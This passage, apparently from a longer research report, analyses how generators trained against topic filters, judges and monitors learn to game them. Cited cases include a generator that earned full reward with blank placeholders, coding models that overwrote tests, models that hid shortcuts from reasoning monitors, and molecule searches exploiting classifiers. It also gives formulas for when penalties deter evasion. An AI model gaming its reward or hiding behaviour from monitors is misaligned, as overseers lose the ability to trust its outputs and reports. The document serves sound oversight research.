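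### An idea generator that learned to submit blanks

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of research ideas in *Debate as Reward*. Of the four systems, it is the only one that produces the same kind of output as the generators discussed here, and the only one in which training changed a model's weights.

The team extracted a research question and a summary of the main idea from each recent paper in their collection. The generator, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, was given only the question and wrote eight ideas. A larger language model judged the ideas one at a time, using the question and summary. It gave a reward of 1 if an idea matched the paper's core method and 0 if it didn't. The team rewarded matches rather than novelty because language models are better at recognising similarity than novelty. They had also tried a judge that assessed novelty in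 several stages, as a conference reviewer might, but this led to new ways of manipulating the novelty rating.

The generator found several ways to earn rewards without good ideas. Some of its outputs were excessively long, some were specific but irrelevant, and others were too vague to be wrong. In the most extreme case, the average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1 by the eleventh. The generator had stopped proposing ideas and wrote only placeholders, such as "your answer here". The judge had been given the real paper's idea, so it filled in the missing answer in its own reasoning, found that this answer matched the paper, and gave the full reward.

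The training method helps explain the sudden rise. As in the Shanghai experiment, only outputs that beat their group's average become more likely. The model therefore learns nothing while all eight outputs score 0, but once a single placeholder scores 1, training makes placeholders more likely. When all eight outputs are placeholders that score 1, the model again learns nothing, so training doesn't move it back towards real ideas. One accidental placeholder, perhaps copied from an example of the required format, could have started this process, although Salimi and colleagues call the placeholders intentional.

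The team found the problem by reading outputs that had received the full reward, and fixed it by changing the judge. To compare possible judges, they had seven experts label 177 ideas from various training runs, including some that had exploited earlier judges. A judge's precision is the share of the ideas it rewarded that deserved the reward, and its recall is the share of deserving ideas that it rewarded.

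| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| One model, one yes-or-no answer | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Review of novelty in several stages | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

In the last design, two copies of the model act as analysts. They break the idea and the paper into their methods and debate whether the methods match, and a third copy reads the debate and decides. This judge had perfect precision, compared with 0.906 for a reduced version with one analyst, but it rejected 70% of the ideas it should have rewarded. Salimi and colleagues chose it because undeserved rewards teach the generator to exploit the judge, while missed rewards only slow learning. A topic filter this strict would discard most of the permitted ideas along with the prohibited ones.

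The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The recall and accuracy figures imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas deserved a reward and that the final judge rewarded about 17 of them. Even with no mistakes in 17 rewards, the true share of undeserved rewards could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence, about the same as the 15% measured for the single-answer judge. The team also compared more than 50 prompts on the same 177 ideas, so the winning design may be partly fitted to those particular ideas.

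Precision also depends on how many ideas deserve a reward, just as contamination depends on how many are prohibited. About a third of the test cases deserved one, but hardly any ideas did early in training, when the average reward was close to zero. The table implies that the single-answer judge rewarded about 4% of undeserving ideas. If only 2% of the generator's ideas deserved a reward, about 80% of this judge's rewards would be mistakes, despite its precision of 0.85 in the test.

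Training with the final judge produced better ideas by one independent measure. Experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions from doctoral students on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model averaged 3.43 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the original model, and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.93. It scored slightly lower on feasibility. These ratings indicate that the trained model was not just producing placeholders, but part of the gain may come from selection, because it wrote ten ideas for each question and kept the one it rated most novel.

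### How far the cases generalise

None of these systems had every feature of an idea generator that seeks novelty under a topic filter.

| System | Did it seek variety? | Could a separate check block a candidate? | Did a language model do the checking? | Was anything off limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital organisms | No | Yes | No | Yes, faster copying |
| ACES | Yes | Only if the code failed | Yes, for the skill labels | No |
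| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, through its archive | No, the check supplied the score | No | Yes, changing the markers |
| Idea generator of Salimi and colleagues | No | No, the judge supplied the reward | Yes | No |
| Automated safety researchers | Only as a condition of entry | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first four cases, the check depended on something that was easier to change than the property it was supposed to measure. An organism could more easily stop copying itself when it received certain inputs than give up its extra speed. A model could more easily write a comment about tree traversal than a puzzle that required it. The check's results looked fine, or even excellent, while it was failing. The researchers found the problem in other evidence, such as replication rates in the main environment or the text of the rewarded ideas.

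A sudden improvement deserves a closer look, but it can be legitimate. The physicist Mario Krenn told Dharna and colleagues about a program he wrote in 2014 to search for quantum optics experiments. It stored useful arrangements of equipment and reused them, much as an archive does. Krenn had assumed that the equipment he allowed could produce entangled states of at most nine dimensions, but the program found one with ten. After discussing it with his supervisor for several days, he realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he hadn't known about.

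A check that has worked against one generator may fail against a better one. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play NetHack, a game set in a dungeon, with rewards based on a language model's judgement of what counts as progress. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, but did so without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random, and waited until one of them looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted that monster as the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not discovered this method in the same environment, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

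The two collections differ somewhat on whether repairs eventually succeed. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers working on automatic program repair blocked one trick after another until the system produced correct programs. Dharna and colleagues expect a continuing arms race in which new defences lead to new exploits. Lehman and colleagues' earlier collection also contains some support for this view. When an evolutionary search for low-energy forms of carbon placed all the atoms at a single point, the physicists corrected their energy model. The search then found a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

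Neither collection can show how common such failures are. Lehman and colleagues invited stories through mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a collection of "greatest hits". Dharna and colleagues chose 26, of which 16 were new first-hand accounts. Both collections included only surprising stories, so they largely leave out projects in which the check worked as intended. Thirty-two stories could have come from 100 projects, in which case about a third had the problem, or from 10,000, in which case it was very rare.

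There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers usually treat these results as a nuisance, fix the bug and never publish what happened, as Lehman and colleagues point out. Failures that nobody notices also go unreported. A prohibited idea in respectable language is harder to spot than the placeholders, which were obvious to anyone who read them, so the collections probably underrepresent the kind of failure that matters most for topic filters.

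## Does it matter whether flagged ideas are discarded or punished?

If a company only ranks the output of a fixed generator, discarding a flagged idea has the same effect as giving it a very low score. The choice matters once training changes the generator's weights. A penalty gives the generator a negative reward for each flagged idea, which makes similar ideas less probable, while discarding the idea gives no negative reward. Neither method changes the reward for a prohibited idea that the filter passes.

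### What a generator learns from flagged ideas

Suppose the company trains its generator with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method from the Shanghai experiment, which compares each idea's score with the average of its group. In a group of eight ideas, the filter flags four casino games. Three ordinary products pass the filter and earn 1 point each for format. A savings club with a prize draw also passes and earns 2 points, one for format and one for looking novel. With screening, the program averages only the scores of the four ideas that passed. With a penalty, each casino game scores −1 and counts towards the average.

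| Idea | Distance from the average with screening | Distance from the average with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each casino game | Not counted | −1.125 |
| Each ordinary allowed product | −0.25 | +0.875 |
| Savings club with a prize draw | +0.75 | +1.875 |

In both cases, training makes the savings club more probable, and its lead over the allowed products is 1 point. (Some versions of the method also divide by the spread of the scores, which makes the lead smaller when there is a penalty.) The main difference is that the penalty directly makes the casino games less probable, while screening doesn't, because it has the same effect as giving them an exactly average score.

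Screening can also teach a generator to get past the filter, even when flagged ideas receive no negative reward. In the earlier example, 97,120 of 100,000 product ideas passed the filter, and 100 of these were gambling products. Suppose the company trains its generator to imitate all the surviving ideas, and it does so perfectly. The next 100,000 ideas then contain about 103 gambling products, compared with 2,000 before. This is a large improvement, but the filter passes all 103, so it misses about as many as before and its catch rate on gambling ideas has fallen from 95% to zero. An operator who watched only the number of flags would see it drop from 2,880 to zero and might conclude that the problem was gone.

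The result is worse if the company trains on only the most novel survivors. Assuming prohibited ideas average two standard deviations higher on novelty, those the filter missed made up 11% of the survivors scoring above 3. A generator that imitated these survivors exactly would propose gambling 11% of the time, and the filter would pass all of it. Real training is less exact, because a model that imitates savings clubs may still sometimes propose a casino game.

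### How far reward training can multiply missed ideas

Reward training usually includes a pull towards the original model, which stops the generator from changing too much. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the original model proposes idea $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability after training, and $r(x)$ the reward. Training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

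The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the original. The number $\beta$ sets how much this movement costs. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the ranking formula of Artiles and colleagues.)

To find the best $\pi$, we differentiate with respect to each $\pi(x)$ and add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

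$$r(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - \beta - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives

$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that is the same for every idea. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each idea by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, up to that constant. If every missed idea earns $r_m$ and every allowed idea that passes earns $r_a$, the constant cancels when we divide one group's probability by the other's:

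$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_m - r_a)/\beta}.$$

In the gambling example, the old odds are 100 to 97,020. Suppose missed ideas have a reward advantage of 1, as they would if each earned a novelty point and allowed ideas did not. The table shows what share of the ideas that pass after training are missed ideas, for the company's filter and for one that misses a tenth as many gambling ideas.

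| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Missed share, company's filter | Missed share, better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.28% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.76% | 0.08% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 69% |

When $\beta$ is 0.2, the gambling ideas that pass the filter are a nuisance for the company, but at 0.1 they make up almost all the ideas that pass. The better filter helps a lot at 0.2 but not enough at 0.1. If missed ideas had no reward advantage, their share would stay at 0.10% for every $\beta$, and if they earned less than allowed ideas, training would remove them.

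These figures rest on strong assumptions. The filter gives the same verdict every time it sees the same idea, the reward stays fixed, and training reaches the exact optimum. A growing archive would break the second assumption, since it lowers the reward for further savings clubs. The reward advantage is also the same for every missed idea. If rewards vary and follow a normal distribution in each group, the odds are instead multiplied by

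$$\exp\left(\frac{\mu_m-\mu_a}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma_m^2-\sigma_a^2}{2\beta^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of each group's rewards. With equal spreads, this is the same formula as before. But suppose missed ideas average 1 lower than allowed ones and have a spread of 1.5 compared with 1. Training then lowers their share if $\beta$ is above 0.625 and raises it if $\beta$ is below that. At $\beta = 1$ it multiplies their odds by about 0.7, and at $\beta = 0.3$ by about 37. So mild training can make the generator look safer even when stronger training with the same scores would do the opposite, much as light and heavy ranking did in best-of-N selection.

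On this model, penalizing flagged ideas and screening them out leave the same share of missed ideas among those that pass. A penalty of $P$ multiplies the probability of flagged ideas by $e^{-P/\beta}$ but doesn't apply to missed or allowed ideas, so the odds between those two stay the same. The size of the penalty therefore doesn't appear in the formula for missed ideas.

A real penalty can do better or worse because a language model doesn't store a separate probability for every idea. Making casino games less probable also makes similar ideas less probable. If the generator learns to avoid what these games have in common, which is people paying for a chance at a prize, savings clubs with prize draws become less probable too. If it learns to avoid casino vocabulary, the penalty mostly changes the wording. We can't determine from the algebra which of these happens.

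### A benchmark on coding tasks

*Steering RL Training*, a project from the MATS research training programme, compared penalties and screening directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. The environment had a loophole that let the model replace the program that tested its answers. The researchers counted an answer as reward hacking if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

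Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers, close to the 0.10% in the gambling example. In every run without an intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end, the models hacked 79% of the time on new problems. A behaviour that starts at one in a thousand can therefore become common, at least when a hacked answer earns the full reward and honest success is rare.

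The researchers then added a monitor that flagged hacks, as a topic filter flags ideas. They either gave the flagged answer a penalty that cancelled the reward for a correct answer, or screened it out of the training update. They ran each combination three times. With a perfect monitor, hacking fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and both methods produced models that solved more new problems than a model trained without the loophole.

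Surprisingly, some hacking survived a perfect screen. According to the researchers, this happened because screening removed the hacks but not the behaviour that went with them. Some answers solved the problem and also replaced the tests, and because they were correct, they stayed in training and became more common. An idea generator could have the same problem with allowed products that resemble gambling, such as a shop that gives random free gifts. If these score well on novelty, training on them may also make paid prize draws more likely, even if the filter catches every paid draw.

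Imperfect monitors gave more varied results:

- A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was only about 80% accurate during the penalty runs, but these ended with 0% hacking. With screening, one of three runs learned to hack.
- A perfect monitor with some of its verdicts flipped, to make it 90% accurate, did worse with a penalty than the probe did. One run learned to hack, and the average over three runs was 15%.
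- A language model acting as judge was about 50% accurate during training, though it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks. The penalty still gave protection, but two of three screening runs learned to hack.

Overall, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run, which slightly favours penalties. If there were 15 runs of each kind (five monitors with three runs each), chance alone would split these five runs at least this unevenly about a third of the time. The result with the perfect monitor and the difference in mechanism make the case for penalties somewhat stronger than the count alone does.

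Inaccurate monitors hurt coding performance with either method, because screening threw away good answers and penalties punished them. At the same level of monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). In the gambling example, the filter would wrongly flag the app that blocks betting sites. Screening would discard that app each time, while a penalty would teach the generator not to propose such apps.

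Two failures in the benchmark can also happen with a topic filter. One comes from discarding too many ideas. Five ideas that the filter misses make up 2% of a batch of 256. If the filter discards 206 others, those five make up 10% of the remaining 50 and have far more influence on the next update. In one screening run, the monitor was discarding over half the answers when hacking took over.

The other failure comes from a penalty that is too small. In a run with the 90% accurate monitor, a hack that slipped through earned 3.5, and one that the monitor caught earned 0.5 after the penalty. The average was $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$. An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5, so hacking still paid. In general, if an undetected hack earns $R$, the honest alternative earns $A$, and the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of hacks, the penalty $P$ has to satisfy

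$$P > \frac{R-A}{c}.$$

Here this gives $3/0.9$, or about 3.33. The researchers used 3. They calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for hacks to −0.1, though it would also have punished mistakenly flagged answers more heavily.

This arithmetic is less encouraging for a topic filter, because its errors can depend on how an idea is written. Flipping a monitor's verdicts creates errors that don't, so every kind of hack faces the same 90% chance of a penalty. A topic filter may catch 95% of gambling ideas on average but almost none of the savings clubs. For those, $c$ is close to zero, and no realistic penalty is large enough to deter them. Raising the penalty would instead suppress casino games, which the filter already handles, and betting blockers, which the company wants.

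The monitors in the benchmark also made some regular errors. In runs where the model learned to hack despite the probe or the judge, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In the other runs it barely fell or improved. The researchers found changes in the answers that might have helped them get past the monitor, but they call the evidence suggestive because there were few of these runs.

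### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

A penalty can also change what a model mentions more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which Google had not meant to affect the reward. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

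Over this small run, which was not part of any production model, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but shortcut-associated features of its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

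If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned in the model's reasoning roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by that reasoning would have seen a clear improvement.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model take more shortcuts, because ordinary reward training can also do that, as it did in the coding benchmark.

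OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating reduced the cheating somewhat but left almost all of the rest undetectable to the monitor. The penalty applied to the model's reasoning, while the rest of the reward depended on its solution. A topic filter reads the idea itself, so an idea generator can't get past it simply by changing its reasoning. However, a penalty may still lead the generator to change a proposal's stated purpose and leave its steps as they were.

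### Why training against imperfect judges often works

Training a model against an imperfect check may be reasonable despite these results, and developers do it all the time. In ordinary preference training, a language model earns rewards for answers that people or another model prefer, and these judges make many mistakes. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that this method has still produced models that are helpful and honest in most contexts. It quotes the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all model training applies pressure to some stand-in for good behaviour, so it makes little sense to object to one just because it is imperfect.

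This argument is strong and consistent with the formula above. Training against a judge does little harm if bad answers that fool the judge earn no more than good answers, or if the pull towards the original model is strong. With a reward advantage of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the missed share rises only from 0.10% to 0.28%. The essay also quotes a related framework by Kaufmann and colleagues. They found that penalties on a model's reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor when the penalties conflicted with the reward for the model's output, but not when the two were independent or favoured the same behaviour. For an idea generator, the filter and the novelty score conflict when prohibited ideas score higher on novelty than allowed ones.

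The remaining faults of today's models are also consistent with this account. The essay lists, among other faults, overselling incomplete work and making failures less obvious, both of which a judge will often miss. The essay's author thinks further training is more likely to remove such faults than to hide them, but is not confident of this.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) examines when training against a detector leaves a model honest. The researchers built a coding environment in which models learned to cheat by writing the expected test answers into their code, and penalized them when a probe detected deception. They distinguish three outcomes: the model may remain honest, its internal activity may change so that the probe no longer detects the deception, or it may write deceptive text that doesn't trigger the probe.

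Internal activity changed because of ordinary drift during training, with or without a penalty. The penalty encouraged only the evasive text, and Taufeeque and colleagues show that theory predicts this result for this family of training methods. For a topic filter that checks only finished ideas, evasive text is the outcome that matters.

Training could produce honest models when both the penalty and the pull towards the original model were strong enough. The formula helps explain why the pull matters, because a larger $\beta$ makes any reward advantage count for less. But a larger $\beta$ also limits how far training can move the generator towards novel ideas. The penalty helps only to the extent that the detector still catches some versions of the behaviour.

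An earlier study by the same organisation, FAR.AI, suggests roughly how good a detector has to be. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, models trained by reinforcement learning against a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, or with a strong pull towards an honest original model, they lied less than 25% of the time. The gambling filter's 95% seems well above the threshold, but the company measured it on ordinary brainstorms, and a threshold for one kind of lie in one dataset may not apply to research ideas.

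Developers can also avoid much of the problem by discarding whole models after training. The same essay describes an example by Matt MacDermott in which 90% of possible training methods produce a misaligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers add a penalty for failing the test during training, every model easily learns to pass, whether or not it is aligned, so only 10% of the models that pass are aligned. If they train without the test and then discard the models that fail it, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 pass, so half of the remaining models are aligned.

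This seems to contradict the coding benchmark, where penalties did better than discarding. But in the benchmark, the surviving answers went back into training, so the model could still learn from whatever the monitor missed. In MacDermott's example, the surviving answers aren't used for training. A company with an idea generator could do the same by filtering the final list and training on neither the filter's verdicts nor the surviving ideas. Ranking could still raise the share of ideas on that list that the filter missed, but it couldn't make the generator produce more of them. The example also assumes that penalties do no good at all, which the benchmark shows isn't always true.

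### Does reward training make a generator more inventive?

A generator has to find a wording that the filter misses before training can reward it. An experiment from January 2026 suggests that reward training makes generators less inventive, so they would presumably find fewer of these wordings.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose improvements to AI training. Another model turned each idea into code, and an automated system ran it. In one environment, the ideas were supposed to make a small language model learn better within 25 minutes. The reward increased with that model's performance, and an idea whose code failed earned zero.

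Over 68 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. The generator had mostly learned to repeat two simple ideas that ran reliably. One replaced a standard component with a similar one, and the other averaged saved versions of the model. These two ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals in the first round and 119 by the end. The generator also wrote much less reasoning before each proposal, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complicated and failed more often.

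The reward didn't include novelty, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a novelty score. Si and colleagues briefly tried penalizing similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the early rounds. They also tested an evolutionary search, which put earlier results into the prompt without changing the model's weights. In some cases it found better and better ideas, including one that cut the time to reach a target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. However, the search used stronger models than the training experiment did, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights.

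A generator that narrows in this way may never discover a rare blind spot in the filter. If one proposal in a thousand is an idea the filter misses, a round of 128 proposals contains at least one such idea about 12% of the time, and a generator that soon settles on safe ideas may stop producing the missed ones. The calculation with $\beta$ leaves this out because it assumes training eventually takes account of every idea the original model could propose.

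But narrowing makes things worse if one of the favourites is an idea the filter missed. The coding model's hacks were even rarer at first, yet it found them in every unprotected run, and the generator that Salimi and colleagues trained settled on blank placeholders once these earned the full reward. Likewise, a generator that found the savings club early could end up proposing it in most of its answers without having to be any more inventive, unless a growing archive lowered the reward for it.

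## How can one tell learned evasion from ordinary filter error?

A prohibited idea that passes the filter looks the same whether training made the generator more likely to write it or the filter just made a mistake. To tell which happened, an operator needs to know how often the filter made such mistakes before training, and needs a second judgement that was not used in training. Researchers who design molecules have argued about how to make this comparison since 2019. Their dispute shows how easy it is to mistake ordinary disagreement between classifiers for evidence that a generator is exploiting one of them.

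### A dispute over molecule generators

A molecule generator proposes molecules that a classifier predicts will act on a chosen protein. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) asked whether the high-scoring molecules were promising or merely suited the classifier that scored them. They used datasets for three proteins (EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2) and split each dataset into halves with the same proportion of active molecules. For each protein they trained three random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. A forest's score for a molecule is the share of its trees that classify the molecule as active.

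One of the three forests, trained on the first half of the data, guided the generator. The other two served only as control classifiers. The model control was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the data control was trained on the second half.

Suppose a molecule scores 0.8 on the guiding forest, 0.6 on the model control and 0.3 on the data control. The guiding forest and the model control were trained on the same molecules, so the gap of 0.2 between them comes from randomness in training. The data control was trained on different molecules, so its gap of 0.5 from the guiding forest also includes quirks of the half of the data used to train the guiding forest. An error that all three forests share produces no gap.

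Renz and colleagues ran three search algorithms ten times on each dataset: a genetic algorithm that changes and combines molecules, a neural network that writes molecules as text and retrains on its own best attempts, and a particle swarm that searches a numerical encoding of molecules. For every algorithm and dataset, the guiding score rose faster than the control scores, and the data control score sometimes stalled or fell. The team concluded that the algorithms were exploiting biases in the guiding forest, and advised stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

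They also showed how little it takes to satisfy a permissive novelty measure. Their program AddCarbon inserts one carbon atom at a random position in a known molecule. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, reports that AddCarbon got a perfect novelty score of 1.000 because the benchmark counted any molecule outside the training set as new. AddCarbon also beat four of five real generators on a measure of how closely their output resembles real molecules. A novelty measure based on embedding distance would score such a small edit much lower.

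Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that Renz and colleagues had assumed, without testing it, that the random forest classifiers agree about high-scoring molecules without optimisation. If they don't agree, a gap between their scores isn't evidence of exploitation. To test the assumption, Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before training the classifiers, then enlarged this held-out set tenfold with close chemical variants.

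The forests already scored these molecules differently. Among those with the highest guiding scores, the guiding and data control scores differed by about 0.3 on average. On EGFR, the top held-out molecules had guiding scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2. So a search that found ordinary molecules with high guiding scores would also have produced a large gap. The datasets were small, at 842, 667 and 842 molecules. The EGFR set had only 40 active molecules, so each forest was trained on about 20 active ones.

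Langevin and colleagues then calculated what control scores to expect at each step of a search. They divided the guiding score into 25 bands and used the held-out molecules to find how the control scores vary within each band. If $P_t(s)$ is the share of molecules generated at step $t$ that fall in band $s$, the expected distribution of control scores $c$ is

$$P_t(c) = \sum_s P(c \mid s)\,P_t(s).$$

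The observed control scores did not fall below the range that should contain 95% of these values, so ordinary disagreement could account for the gap. This is a lenient test, however, because the range covers individual molecules while the observed scores are averages over many, and an average can drop a long way without leaving a range that wide. Langevin and colleagues say that the algorithms may still have exploited biases.

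They next looked for tasks on which the forests agreed from the start. For a fourth protein, ALDH1, they chose 173 related molecules from a set of 464, paired 128 of them by similarity, and split each pair between the two halves. For JAK2, they kept the original data but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules at the end of each branch instead of one. The larger minimum makes it harder for a forest to memorise single examples. They ran the same three algorithms ten times each, for 151 rounds. This time the guiding and control scores showed no major difference.

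The new result shows that optimisation doesn't always make the scores diverge. What removed the gap is less clear, because Langevin and colleagues also started the searches from the held-out molecules instead of a general chemical database. Pairing similar molecules across the two halves also made the data control more like the guiding forest, and so more likely to share its errors. Some of the ALDH1 molecules that the neural network produced had long chains of sulphur atoms and were nothing like usable drugs, although the control scores had stayed close to the guiding score.

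### Later evidence on the dispute

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, note that the two studies led to no consensus, and offer a theory that explains why controls detect some errors and not others. Let $\hat f$ be the classifier or other predictor that guides the search, $f_\infty$ the predictor that the same method would produce from unlimited data of the same kind, and $f^\star$ the true property. If $J(G, f)$ is the average score that $f$ gives to the output of generator $G$, then the amount by which the guiding predictor overrates that output is

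$$J(G,\hat f) - J(G,f^\star) = \underbrace{J(G,\hat f) - J(G,f_\infty)}_{\text{too little data}} + \underbrace{J(G,f_\infty) - J(G,f^\star)}_{\text{limits of the method}}.$$

The error from too little data shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of examples, but the error from the method's limits remains with any amount of data and tends to grow as the generator moves away from the examples. A data control can help estimate only the error from too little data, because with more data the control would approach the same $f_\infty$ as the guiding predictor. Even that estimate is poor, because a predictor trained on part of a small dataset has an error about as large as the one it is supposed to measure.

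Kajino and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true property. When the predictor had 128 examples, the error from the method was about twice the error from the data, so a control of the same type would have missed about two-thirds of the overestimate.

A more recent experiment, in *PairIT* (Lawrence, Vani and colleagues, 2026), includes the comparison that Langevin and colleagues asked for. It measured how often two predictors agreed on the labels of test-set molecules and of generated ones. Both predictors were trained on the same data, and one had also ranked the generated candidates.

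| Property | Agreement on test molecules | Agreement on generated molecules |
|---|---|---|
| BACE (inhibits an enzyme) | 83.5% | 63.0% |
| BBBP (enters the brain) | 84.9% | 64.7% |
| HIV (acts against the virus) | 69.7% | 51.9% |
| hERG (toxic to the heart) | 87.6% | 71.8% |

The predictors already disagreed before generation began, as Langevin and colleagues would expect, but their disagreement grew considerably afterwards, as Renz and colleagues would expect. The comparison doesn't match molecules by their guiding score, so some of the drop in agreement may come from comparing top candidates with ordinary molecules. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, also found that a search for EGFR drugs that didn't account for the reliability of its predictions produced molecules far from both the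 training data and known drugs. The theory predicts large errors for such molecules, although they did not measure the molecules' true properties.

For any filter, I think a gap between two classifiers means little by itself but is worth investigating if it grows beyond its starting level.

### Applying the design to a topic filter

The company with the gambling filter can make the same comparison. Before training starts, the generator writes a large batch of ideas from a fixed set of prompts. The filter and a control classifier score every idea, and the company records how often the control flags ideas that the filter passes. It repeats the test with the same prompts at intervals during training.

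The comparison should account for changes in the filter score, as Langevin and colleagues did with the guiding score. The table gives invented figures for the ideas that pass the filter.

| Filter score | Control flags before training | Share of passing ideas before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.5% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

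Before training, the control flags 1.2% of passing ideas overall. After training, the ideas have lower filter scores, so the expected figure falls to 0.66%. If the control actually flags 3%, that is more than four times the expected figure. But if training had moved ideas towards the threshold, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected figure would be 2.85%, and 3% would not be alarming.

A control and the filter can give different results for harmless reasons, such as when the generator has started proposing unfamiliar but allowed products, so people have to read some of the ideas. They should see ideas from before and after training in random order, with scores and dates hidden, and judge them by the written definition of gambling. If an idea is too vague to judge, they should be able to record that instead of passing it.

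Expert judgements can't serve as an independent check once they feed back into the system. Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, had chemists confirm or reject high predicted scores, then retrained the predictor on their answers. This improved the predictor but also made the chemists' opinions part of what the generator was optimising. A control also loses some of its independence if a company uses it to decide when to stop training, as Renz and colleagues advised. The company then needs another control, or fresh expert reviews, to judge the version it chose.

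To separate learning from ranking, the company should review ideas before the novelty score ranks them. Ranking can fill a shortlist with ideas the filter missed, but it can't change what a fixed generator writes. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) describes a search for small antibody fragments that used 53% of its budget on one starting structure because the guiding model rated it highly. A separate model passed none of the resulting designs. This check exposed a serious problem, but not learned evasion, because the search steered the generator without retraining it.

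In a system that learns through its archive, the company can restore the original archive and rerun the same prompts. If the extra missed ideas disappear, the archive caused them. When training changes the generator's weights, the company can train a second copy with the same novelty reward but no feedback from the filter. If both copies write the same number of ideas that the filter misses, the novelty reward is enough to explain them. If the copy trained with the filter writes more, the filter's feedback probably taught it which wordings pass.

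The test has to use fresh output from the current generator. A fixed set of test ideas can't replace it, because an unchanged filter classifies those ideas the same way before and after training, however much the generator's output has changed.

### What different patterns suggest

Pass rates alone are almost useless for detecting learned evasion. The gambling filter passed 97.12% of the original ideas. That rate would rise to 99.00% if the generator stopped proposing gambling, since the filter wrongly flags 1% of allowed ideas, and to 99.02% if the generator kept proposing as much gambling but learned to get all of it past the filter.

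The filter's catch rate can also mislead, as it did when the generator learned to imitate the ideas that survived screening. A better measure is the number of misses per 1,000 generated ideas, which rises only if the generator produces more ideas that the filter misses.

In the table below, "expected" means the control's flag rate before training, adjusted for filter scores as above. Experts judge which ideas are violations.

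| Pass rate | Control flags among unranked passing ideas | Violations that pass, per 1,000 generated ideas | Share of violations on the shortlist | Likely explanation |
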